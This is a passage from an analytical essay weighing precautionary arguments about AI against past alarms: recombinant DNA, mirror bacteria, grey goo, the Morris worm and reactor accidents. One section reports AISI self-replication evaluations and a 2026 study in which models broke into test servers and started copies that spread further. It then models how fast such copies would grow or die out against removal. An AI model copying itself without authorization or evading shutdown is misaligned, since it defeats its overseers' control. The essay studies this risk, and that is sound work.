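The alarm over recombinant DNA started with the research plan of Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford in December 1970. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She hoped to learn how the virus causes cancer. In the summer of 1971 she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, insisted that Berg stop the work. He feared that if the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry cancer genes from one person's gut to another's.

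*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first, and that Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, told him she would not go on. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973, however, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance and, with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog DNA into it. Several biologists then asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president turned to Berg.

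Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), as a letter in *Science* in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for careful thought before anyone joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although they had the most to gain from going ahead.

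The letter does not mention extinction. The worst specific harm it named was more cancer and other disease, though it also warned that new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects. The pause could end either once scientists had better evaluated the hazards or once they had adequate means of preventing spread. A biologist could meet the second condition with a good enough laboratory, without proving that the organism was harmless. The argument for caution about AI includes no such alternative to proving harmlessness.

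About 150 people, including scientists, lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After four days, most of the scientists agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976.

The guidelines matched the precautions to the suspected danger. Physical containment ranged from P1 to P4. P1 required only ordinary good practice. P3 kept the whole laboratory at low pressure so that air flowed inwards, and P4 required airlocks and showers, as for the deadliest known germs. Biological containment ranged from EK1 to EK3. EK1 required a laboratory strain called K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened form of K-12 that should leave only one bacterium in 100 million alive outside the laboratory.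 For EK3, researchers had to confirm that weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

Walls and airlocks reduce N, the number of organisms that escape. A weakened strain also reduces R, the average number of descendants each one leaves, and reducing R matters more. If ten billion EK2 bacteria escaped, about a hundred would survive on average. That is enough to start a growing population if they can multiply, but they are harmless if R is below one.

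### How the fear faded

Researchers could test whether K-12, a strain of E. coli, would multiply in the human gut. In 1975 British volunteers swallowed large doses of it, and within days it had disappeared from their guts. Infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that inserting foreign DNA into K-12 would not accidentally turn it into an epidemic germ. The same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to have any effect in a bacterium than they had thought.

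Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, because even a tiny dose infects a mouse and the infection is easy to detect. Working under P4 conditions, their team put the virus's entire DNA into weakened K-12, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. This was close to the accident Pollack had feared, but with mice instead of people. The mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some injected preparations of the altered DNA did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself.

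Many biologists took these results, published in 1979, as proof that the danger was negligible. In *Nature* that year, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon reasonably questioned whether the experiments had assessed all the risks, since one virus in one weak strain cannot represent every combination. But the experiments did test the route that had first caused alarm, and it worked poorly. Looser NIH rules took effect in January 1979, the NIH relaxed them again in 1980, and by the early 1980s most work with K-12 required little more than ordinary care.

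The Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis gave a reason for calm similar to the physicists' argument from cosmic rays. Gut bacteria have always been exposed to DNA from dead animal cells, and must occasionally have taken some up. Since no plague of such hybrids has appeared, he thought they must compete badly. The argument is good for mixtures that have had a chance to arise in nature, but weaker for ones designed on purpose. Nielsen cites an engineered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, which its makers had not intended. Fear of the 1970s experiments faded, but engineered organisms in general still cause concern.

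### Was the pause a mistake?

By the end of the decade James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was saying publicly that the alarm had been needless. On this view, the scientists frightened the public over nothing and then spent years working under their own rules. The rules certainly had drawbacks. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for about seven months from July 1976 and then passed its own ordinance, although according to the National Library of Medicine's history, none of the legal controls proposed in that decade became law. Mertz gave up her experiment, and Cohen and Boyer secured the patents on gene cloning.

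But nobody in 1974 had done the experiments that later made the alarm look needless. Watson's judgment relies on knowledge that the pause helped to produce. The letter called for a programme of risk experiments, and the guidelines could be amended as the results came in. With the evidence they had, scientists could perhaps have kept working with weak strains during the tests, which is roughly what the rules required from 1976.

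The delay was also short, with seven months between the letter and Asilomar. In 1978, scientists working with the new company Genentech got a bacterium to make human insulin, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. Berg later thought the early caution had helped the field succeed, and the National Library of Medicine agrees, partly because the caution calmed the public. That is hard to prove, since nobody knows how the public would have reacted without a pause.

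Recombinant DNA is therefore a poor example for critics who say that fear of ruin would have blocked progress. Biologists acted on an unproved danger from something that could reproduce, and the technology still went ahead. Critics can correctly answer that this was ordinary prudence rather than ruin reasoning, since nobody demanded proof that the risk was zero. But then the case does not show what ruin reasoning would have done. At most, it shows that people can take a speculative danger seriously without banning the technology, if someone can find out whether the danger is real.

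Other critics thought the meeting's agenda was too narrow. Yi describes complaints that the participants treated the subject as a technical problem, excluded most of the people whom accidents might affect, and did not address the wider ethical and social questions. Commercial pressure was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the pause, and a team racing to clone insulin at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the safety rules. The narrow agenda probably made it possible for the participants to agree in four days, because they could discuss how to contain a bacterium without first settling who should own it or whether people should alter human genes.

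### Life in the mirror

Many of the scientists best placed to build mirror bacteria want nobody to do so. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, or *chirality*, which means that each could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, with few exceptions, and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout. Nobody has made one, and estimates put the ability to do so ten to thirty years away.

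A mirror bacterium should work just as an ordinary one does, because its molecules would still fit one another, but it could evade the immune systems of ordinary organisms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by shape. Certain molecules on a bacterium fit receptors on the body's cells, and immune cells then cut up the bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, which prompts the body to make antibodies. Reversed molecules may not fit the receptors, and in experiments mirror proteins have resisted cutting and often failed to prompt antibodies.

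Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and healthy bodies kill them. If the body barely responded to a mirror bacterium, it might multiply in the blood without the special adaptations that germs normally need to cause disease. Since other animals and plants also rely on recognising molecular shapes, it might infect a very wide range of species. It would also be safe from the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and perhaps from many of the microbes that eat them.

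A mirror bacterium would also have a handicap, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. It could spread outdoors only if its protection from natural enemies outweighed this handicap. For a bacterium, R is the ratio of its division rate to its death rate, and ordinary bacteria in a stable pond have an R of about 1. Nobody has measured the real rates for a mirror bacterium, but invented ones can illustrate the comparison. If it divided a fifth as often as ordinary bacteria and died a tenth as often, its R would be 2 and it would spread. If it divided a twentieth as often, with the same death rate, its R would be ½ and it would die out.

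Davis's argument is not reassuring about mirror life. Evolution works by small changes and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so there is no past case of ordinary life turning into mirror life from which to predict what would happen. *Microbial Primer*, a review of mirror bacteria, describes it as plausible that life also began in mirror form and was outcompeted very early. Even if the first cells did outcompete it, we could infer little from that about a modern bacterium with every molecule reversed.

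### A warning before anything exists

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) traces earlier warnings of the danger to a 1992 piece in *Science*, which said that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". For years, though, this isolation looked like an advantage. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life might be a contained system that would not affect other life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave several million dollars to a group that hoped to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them.

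Church, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay were among the 38 scientists who published a warning about mirror life in December 2024. Adamala and Kay, both biochemists, had once hoped to help create it, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal infections across "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in weaknesses, unless compelling evidence of safety appears, because accidents or evolution might defeat these safeguards, and once one mirror bacterium existed, other people could remove its safeguards or build their own mirror bacteria.

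Ireland describes the warning as one of existential risk to humanity. The article itself refers to irreversible harm but does not predict human extinction. Still, deaths on the scale it describes, combined with crop failures, could plausibly bring down civilization. Unlike myxoma, a mirror bacterium that could live in soil or water would not need its victims to stay alive, so it would face less pressure to become milder.

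Most of the 38 say they were sceptical at first. Their change of mind deserves some weight because several gave up a goal of their own, whereas people who raise alarms usually oppose someone else's work. But it does not measure the risk, and the group calls its analysis uncertain. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, objected that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones and that the alarm was premature.

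The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that participants at a September 2025 workshop in Washington disagreed about the threat, that important evidence was missing, and that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-copying organism. Ellington, who also attended, suggested that making a mirror ribosome, the machine with which a cell builds proteins, might be a red line. This is consistent with his doubt that the bacteria would thrive, because he could still want work to stop before anyone found out.

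Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, Ireland reports, but immune evasion is less certain because immune systems also recognise the sugar chains on cells, and the handedness of these chains already varies among species. Biologists can study such questions using individual mirror molecules, which cannot multiply. They can also observe how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror nutrients, the reverse of the mismatch that mirror bacteria would face with ordinary nutrients. But no safe experiment can test mirror bacteria as fully as Rowe and Martin's mouse experiments tested K-12, because researchers would have to make the organism first.

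### What people have done about it

In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar meeting, scientists, funders and policymakers at a conference there signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for such work. The 2024 authors believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

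Health and security bodies mostly accepted the warning in 2026. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) called catastrophic harm plausible and the benefits few. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* stressed that mirror molecules pose little risk but that the danger rises sharply once something can replicate. In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged American officials to start on laws and treaties at once because these take so long. All three draw mainly on the same 2024 analysis, so their agreement does not independently confirm the danger.

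No binding rules have followed. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had yet to set out any policy. People also disagree about where a ban should begin. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and nearly everyone wants research on them to continue. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told Ireland that a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life seems "a simple ask", but admitted that drawing a line at an earlier stage of research is much harder.

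The recommendation comes close to the argument for caution that critics say proves too much. It rests on an uncertain chance of irreversible disaster and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Few people have objected that the same reasoning would have forbidden electricity, partly because the danger has a stated mechanism and partly because giving up mirror bacteria would mean losing very little. Adamala and colleagues weigh the risk against "relatively limited potential benefits" and note that chemists can make the useful molecules by other means. Their conclusion does not depend on an infinite loss, and it would not apply unchanged to a technology with large benefits and no substitute.

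### A feature that earlier technologies shared

Self-propagation cannot set AI apart from earlier technologies, even if AI turns out to have it. Engineered microbes could already reproduce in the 1970s, and so could the virus in the oral polio vaccine, one of the critics' own examples. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to others. Where too few people are immune, the virus occasionally regains the ability to paralyse, and in several recent years such strains have paralysed more children than wild polio did. Health workers kept using the vaccine because it prevented far more paralysis than it caused.

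The ability to reproduce is relevant to fears of ruin because it means the amount released no longer limits the harm. Biologists have raised this concern twice. One fear faded under testing, and the other involves an organism that does not yet exist. Electric wiring never raised the same concern because faulty cables do not reproduce. What a self-copying machine or program could do depends on what it needs to make another copy.

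## Machines and software that copy themselves

The best-known fear of a self-copying machine concerns the *assembler*, a device that nobody has built. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It would be smaller than a living cell and would build things by placing molecules one at a time, following instructions on a molecular tape. With the right tape and enough materials and energy, it could build another assembler.

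### Sixty-nine billion in ten hours

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's calculation of how fast self-copying machines could multiply. He supposed that a replicator would contain a billion atoms and could handle a million of them a second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would have become about 69 billion. Drexler wrote that the replicators would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two, if the chemicals around them did not run out first.

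Drexler feared that a laboratory accident might release replicators that could feed on living things and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario *grey goo*. The physicist Freeman Dyson had raised a similar worry in a 1972 lecture.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out almost everything that would slow the replicators down. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to account for these limits. Rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy, so machines built mainly of carbon would have to feed on living matter, which supplies both. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and their carbon would make roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Such machines therefore could not consume the Earth's crust, but Drexler's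 replicator could still use up everything alive in about 106 doublings, or 29 hours.

Shortages of particular elements would also slow copying. The designs of the time needed far more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Machines drifting on the wind from a single point would need about a month to cover the globe. That delay would limit an accidental release, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 places could cut it to six hours.

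Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 million joules, so converting all living matter would give off 5 × 10²³. The Earth radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If it warmed by 4°C, or about 1.4%, it would radiate nearly 6% more heat, an increase of about 10¹⁶ watts. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to get rid of the heat. Faster replicators would make the Earth hotter, so people would notice them sooner.

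The 20-month figure is probably too long. Freitas estimates that burning all living matter would release only about a fifth of that energy. The rest would have to come from sunlight, which warms the Earth anyway, so on his assumptions the figure is nearer four months. He also notes that Drexler thought assemblers a thousand times more efficient were possible in theory, although nobody had a design for one. Heat therefore means that replicators would have to either spread slowly or warm their surroundings enough to be noticed, but it doesn't rule out grey goo in the way that energy loss ruled out a burning atmosphere.

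Heat also causes mistakes. Freitas cites a calculation that a tiny force sensor would give a false reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 16% at 1,000 kelvins. Suppose a replicator has a billion atoms, each with a one in a billion chance of going in the wrong place, and one misplaced atom ruins the copy. Only 37% of copies would work, and ten hours of copying would produce about 79,000 replicators instead of 69 billion. Real machines could tolerate some faults, so the example is too strict, but it shows how much Drexler's estimate depends on perfect copying.

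Freitas's most worrying case was an airborne dust of machines that took carbon from carbon dioxide and ran on sunlight. It could black out the sky in two days, with the first measurable dimming only about three and a half hours before full darkness. He hoped that sensitive dust monitors would give earlier warning, and he designed a fleet of machines that could not copy themselves to sweep the air with fine nets. Both the dust and the defences were hypothetical. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had objected in *Wired* that year to Drexler's earlier proposal for a shield of defensive machines, because the shield might itself attack the living world.

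Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch in time every kind of grey goo he had examined. He still called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and reproduce, while allowing computer simulations of them. Like the later recommendation against mirror bacteria, the moratorium would forbid something nobody could yet make.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

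Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the assembler was impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine would have to control many atoms at once to steer a chemical reaction. Because its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argued about this. Drexler replied that assemblers needed no such fingers because they would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours, as they do in reactions with enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions). Smalley answered that known enzymes need water, so a replicator that used them could make biological materials but not steel or silicon. He said a replicator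 that worked without water would depend on a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler said that conveyors and mechanical arms would do the job that water does in a cell, and he referred Smalley to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Smalley replied that if a robot arm pushed two molecules together, they would react, but usually not in the way the designer wanted. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

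The letters did not settle the dispute. The New Atlantis (2004) maintained that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's ideas since he set them out in detail. But Drexler had no assembler to show, and a design that survives criticism on paper can still fail in the laboratory. Smalley's objection was also narrower than it first looks. Bacteria are self-copying machines that work in water, so he could not rule out dangerous replicators in general. At most, he ruled out replicators that would be tougher than life because they did not depend on its chemistry.

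By 2004 Drexler had dropped free-living replicators from his plans. He and Chris Phoenix argued in the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful nanotechnology did not need them. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, describes small robot arms fixed inside a factory. An arm taken out of the factory would be as useless as an unscrewed light bulb. The factory could not move. It could build a second factory, so production could still double repeatedly, but only while people supplied purified materials.

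This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, because nobody designing an efficient factory would make parts that could live in a forest. It is a weaker answer to the fear of an attack. Drexler still held that runaway replicators were physically possible, although nobody could build one with existing tools. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he complained that the fear had hampered rational debate and distracted from more serious issues, such as strategic competition over the technology.

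### An alarm without a trial

Fear of grey goo faded after that, but for a different reason from the fear of recombinant DNA, which biologists had tested. Nobody has made an assembler, so grey goo adds no trial to Laplace's count, though a critic of AI alarm might reasonably want to add it to the list of false alarms.

The episode does count against some people who raise alarms. Drexler called assemblers inevitable, and 40 years later there are none. His scenario also assumed that engineers would build machines able to survive in the wild, when a fixed factory would have served them better. Anyone who predicts disaster from a future technology has to guess its design, and may imagine a frightening one that engineers would have little reason to build.

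### The Morris worm

Software that copies itself has existed for decades and has escaped its makers' control. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The program, of a kind called a *worm*, entered a computer through flaws in common software or by guessing a password, started a copy of itself there and searched for other computers to enter.

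Morris apparently wanted his worm to spread quietly. When a new copy arrived, it checked whether the computer already had one. He expected that some administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he had the new copy keep running anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high because copies reached the same computers again and again. A computer that received 70 visits would end up with about ten extra copies, all competing for its processor. Thousands of computers slowed down or stopped. The usual figure of 6,000 began as a rough guess.

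Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere captured the worm, worked out how it got in and distributed fixes within about a day. Restarting a computer removed the worm, which ran only in memory, but the computer soon caught it again unless somebody had also fixed the flaws. Some institutions disconnected from the network, which protected them but kept the fixes from reaching them. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late to help much.

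Most of the network was working again within days. The worm had only a few ways into a computer and had no way to acquire new ones, so the same repairs worked everywhere. It also destroyed no files. Morris had misjudged how fast his program would spread, and people lost time and money as a result, but they could recover from the mistake.

### What an AI system would need

An AI system needs far more than a worm does to run. It needs its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that largely determine what the system can do, and computers powerful enough to use them. Somebody has to pay for those computers unless the system steals access to them. An AI company keeps the weights of its best models on guarded servers, but anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model.

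Copies will also disappear as people find them and shut them down. If each running copy makes new ones at a rate b, and people remove copies at a rate d, the number of copies N changes as

dN/dt = (b − d)N.

So N grows exponentially if b is greater than d and shrinks towards zero if b is smaller. The ratio b/d is the average number of copies one copy makes before somebody removes it, which corresponds to the reproduction number of a disease.

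The difference between growth and decline can be narrow, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose that a copy earns $60 a day online, pays $50 a day for its computer and needs $200 to set up another copy. Its $10 daily profit pays for a new copy every 20 days, so b is 0.05 a day. If the average copy lasts 30 days before somebody shuts it down, the population doubles about every 42 days. If it lasts only ten days, the population halves about every two weeks. A rise in the price of computing or a fall in the copies' earnings would have the same effect as faster removal.

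The equation describes only the early stage of growth, because it assumes that the supply of computers never runs out and that b and d stay constant. In practice, a thousand copies would attract more attention than ten, which should raise d. Freitas worked out a similar balance for nanomachines. If a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds and a defending machine needs ten seconds to find and disable one, defenders with a hundredth of the replicators' total mass can keep the number of replicators steady. A small defense can therefore be enough if it works fast and is in place before the population grows too large for it.

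### What tests of AI systems have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills a model would need to copy itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of its tests on obtaining weights and computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

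The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. These later stages matter most for the balance between b and d. A real system would also have to complete every stage in order without anybody noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, although it might be able to try again.

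AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and found no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to copy itself. The tests are simplified. A model that fails the component tasks probably cannot copy itself, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could. AISI also acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

AISI's posts up to late October 2026 list no newer results from these tests, but other researchers went further that May. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several models broke into vulnerable test servers and set up working copies there, which then did the same to new targets. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, and from zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight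 model, spread across four machines on three continents after a single human instruction.

These results suggest that AISI's finding about the later stages is out of date, at least for starting a copy. They are less clear evidence of *self*-replication because, according to the website Live in the Future, the Claude and GPT models installed the weights of an open Qwen model, not their own. If so, a capable model could start a chain of copies, but a less capable one would have to continue it. The same page reports that Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its attempts. At that rate, the chain would die out if each copy attacked only one target. A copy that attacked four would produce 1.3 new copies on average, and the chain would grow as long as there were enough vulnerable machines and nobody removed the copies first.

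"Autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical," the paper concludes. That is a fair description of the tests, but the models were following instructions and their targets were vulnerable. The success rates measure whether a copy starts, not how long it lasts once an administrator notices an expensive computer doing unexplained work, so they give some evidence about b and almost none about d. Whether a system would start copying itself without an instruction is a separate question about AI agents acting without authorization.

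### Three kinds of replicator

| | Microbes | Grey goo | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a copy needs | Food, from a host or its surroundings | Energy and suitable elements, mostly from living things | Weights, a powerful computer and electricity |
| Time to make a copy | 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria | 1,000 seconds for Drexler, perhaps 100 for Freitas | Minutes to hours, if a computer is available |
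| Whether copies change | Yes, by mutation | Only if the design allows it | Not by accident, but a system could alter its methods or its copies |
| Who can remove it | Immune systems, doctors and health workers | Defending machines that do not exist | Owners of computers and networks |

The times in the table are misleading for AI because a large file has to be transferred before a new copy can start. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long, and the number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Compression can shrink a model to a quarter of its size or less, but the most capable models are much larger than Qwen3.6-27B, and far fewer computers can run them.

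The need for computers also limits the number of copies. Unlike bacteria, which can turn soil or flesh into more bacteria, a program can spread only to machines that people have already built, and it depends on people to keep the power stations running. An AI system that ran its own mines, factories and power stations would escape this limit, but such a system is hypothetical.

Copying is also less harmful in itself when the replicator is a program. Grey goo would destroy the living world simply by growing, and a germ makes people ill as it multiplies. A million idle copies of an AI system would do little more than waste electricity and inconvenience the computers' owners. The danger depends on what the copies do, and self-propagation matters mainly because more copies could do more and would be harder to shut down.

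AI copies could adapt how they spread more readily than the Morris worm or a microbe. The worm used the same few routes everywhere, and a microbe can't adapt until a useful mutation occurs. The Qwen model in the 2026 tests exploited a different weakness in each machine it spread to, so fixing one weakness would not have protected the other machines. If future systems can keep finding new routes as fast as people close the old ones, repairs like those that stopped the worm in 1988 will work less well.

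People can still switch off any computer they own and know about. But switching off every running copy of an AI model would not remove the files that anyone could use to start another. Health workers faced a smaller version of this problem after eradicating smallpox, because laboratories still held samples of the virus. Governments gathered the known samples into two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Nobody could do the same for a popular open-weight model, which may be on many thousands of private disks.

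## How far a single failure spreads

People may install a technology everywhere even if it does not copy itself. *Global coupling* is connection or sameness across the world that lets one failure reach everywhere. A failure can travel through connections, as when one bank's collapse brings down the banks that lent to it. If systems are the same, one fault can appear in many places at once, even if nothing passes between them.

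### Local and systemic harm

Taleb and his co-authors base their case for precaution on the difference between local harm, which stays near where it began, and systemic harm, which can spread until it affects the whole world. They think analysts can often tell which kind a technology threatens by studying its connections, without predicting any particular accident. *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives examples requested by a biologist: panic spreading among investors, power surges overloading one relay station after another, and infections passing from person to person. In each case the harm keeps moving between connected parts until it meets a boundary.

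Taleb and colleagues class the risk from nuclear power as local, at least in small amounts, because scientists have studied it extensively and an accident's effects are much smaller than global. Governments can therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power in large quantities, but they do not say whether the world's 400 or so reactors are already too many.

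They class genetically modified crops as a systemic risk for two reasons. The crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody could then remove the new genes from the wild. Farmers also plant a few crops over enormous areas, and by 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. A harmful variety from traditional breeding would probably die out locally before many farmers had adopted it, but an engineered one might cover a continent before anyone noticed the harm.

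Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, replies that the line is arbitrary. He compares two potatoes that both lack a certain starch. Breeders made one by splicing DNA and the other by causing random mutations, yet only the spliced potato counts as genetically modified. The reply to Charles strengthens this objection by citing a 2004 report that ranked breeding methods by how likely they were to have unintended effects. Random mutation ranked as more likely to have them than any kind of splicing. Taleb and his co-authors answer that the ranking was about genetic effects and might differ for ecological ones. They also concede that enough mutation would be worrying. But then the risk depends on how far a plant differs from its ancestors, and whether it was spliced is a poor guide to that.

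Monoculture can arise without genetic engineering. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared a trait that made them vulnerable. Breeders had introduced the trait by ordinary crossing. Seed companies soon switched to other varieties.

*Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post, argues that nature has many ways of restoring its balance, so any harm from modified crops would probably be local and finite. Even invasive species, which the post describes as far riskier than modified crops, can devastate an ecosystem without making it collapse. Taleb and his co-authors wrote that oceans, deserts and mountains limit the spread of disturbances, but that global transport now carries species and diseases across them. They did not show that a modified crop would do serious harm after crossing those barriers. Maize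 can hardly reproduce without farmers, because its kernels stay on the cob, so it grows where people plant it. An engineered gene could also spread to every maize field on Earth without doing any harm.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts arguments that rest on the burden of proof, but he thinks Taleb is right to separate risks that harm people independently, such as car crashes, from those that harm many together, such as wars. A commenter on his blog complained that nobody had clearly defined "systemic". Nuclear power shows why it helps to ask separately whether a failure can spread from one unit to another and whether many units share the same fault.

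### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Some Welsh farmers could not sell their sheep freely until 2012. The worst contamination covered about 150,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, where some six million people lived.

The clearest harm was to children who drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The UN Information Service's *UN Scientific Committee launches a new evaluation of thyroid cancer data* (2018) gives about 20,000 cases of thyroid cancer between 1991 and 2015 among people from the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident. The committee attributed about 5,000 of these cases, or one in four, to radiation. Few of these patients died, because doctors can usually treat the disease.

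The wider toll is harder to establish. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and governments, described whole-body doses not much above those from natural background radiation. The effects of such low doses are too small to measure, so scientists extrapolate from high doses and assume that harm is proportional to dose. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* gives the standard estimate, a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. If six million people each received 10 millisieverts, which is close to the average that UN scientists later calculated, the expected number of deaths is

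6,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 3,000.

More than a million of the same people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra deaths. Baverstock and Williams objected that the focus on thyroid cancer had drawn attention away from other possible effects, and the true number may be higher. But even if all 400 reactors had accidents like Chernobyl, each affecting as many people, the same calculation gives 1.2 million deaths over several decades, which would be a terrible disaster but not ruin.

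The Chernobyl explosion did not set off accidents at other reactors. A chain reaction needs neutrons to pass between pieces of fuel inside one core, and neutrons from a damaged plant do not reach the core of another. Fallout landing on a distant reactor does not make it overheat. In 1987, operators restarted the reactor that shared a building with the destroyed one, and they ran it until 2000.

Three reactors failed together at Fukushima Daiichi. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan, and eleven reactors along the coast shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that cooled these reactors needed electricity. At Fukushima Daiichi the earthquake damaged the power lines and the tsunami wrecked the backup equipment. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, found that the cores overheated and melted in all three reactors that had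 been running there. The other eight reactors shut down safely, including four at a plant about 12 kilometres away.

Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima because one flood had disabled the equipment they all relied on. Damage also spread directly between reactors when hydrogen from reactor 3 leaked through shared ducts into the building of reactor 4, which was not running, and exploded. But the damage did not spread from one plant to another, and engineers elsewhere had time to look for the same weakness. Several countries added equipment to cope with a long loss of power. *Fukushima 10 Years On* (Dalton, 2021) reports the IAEA's claim that virtually all its members with nuclear plants had completed stress tests.

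### Why blackouts stop

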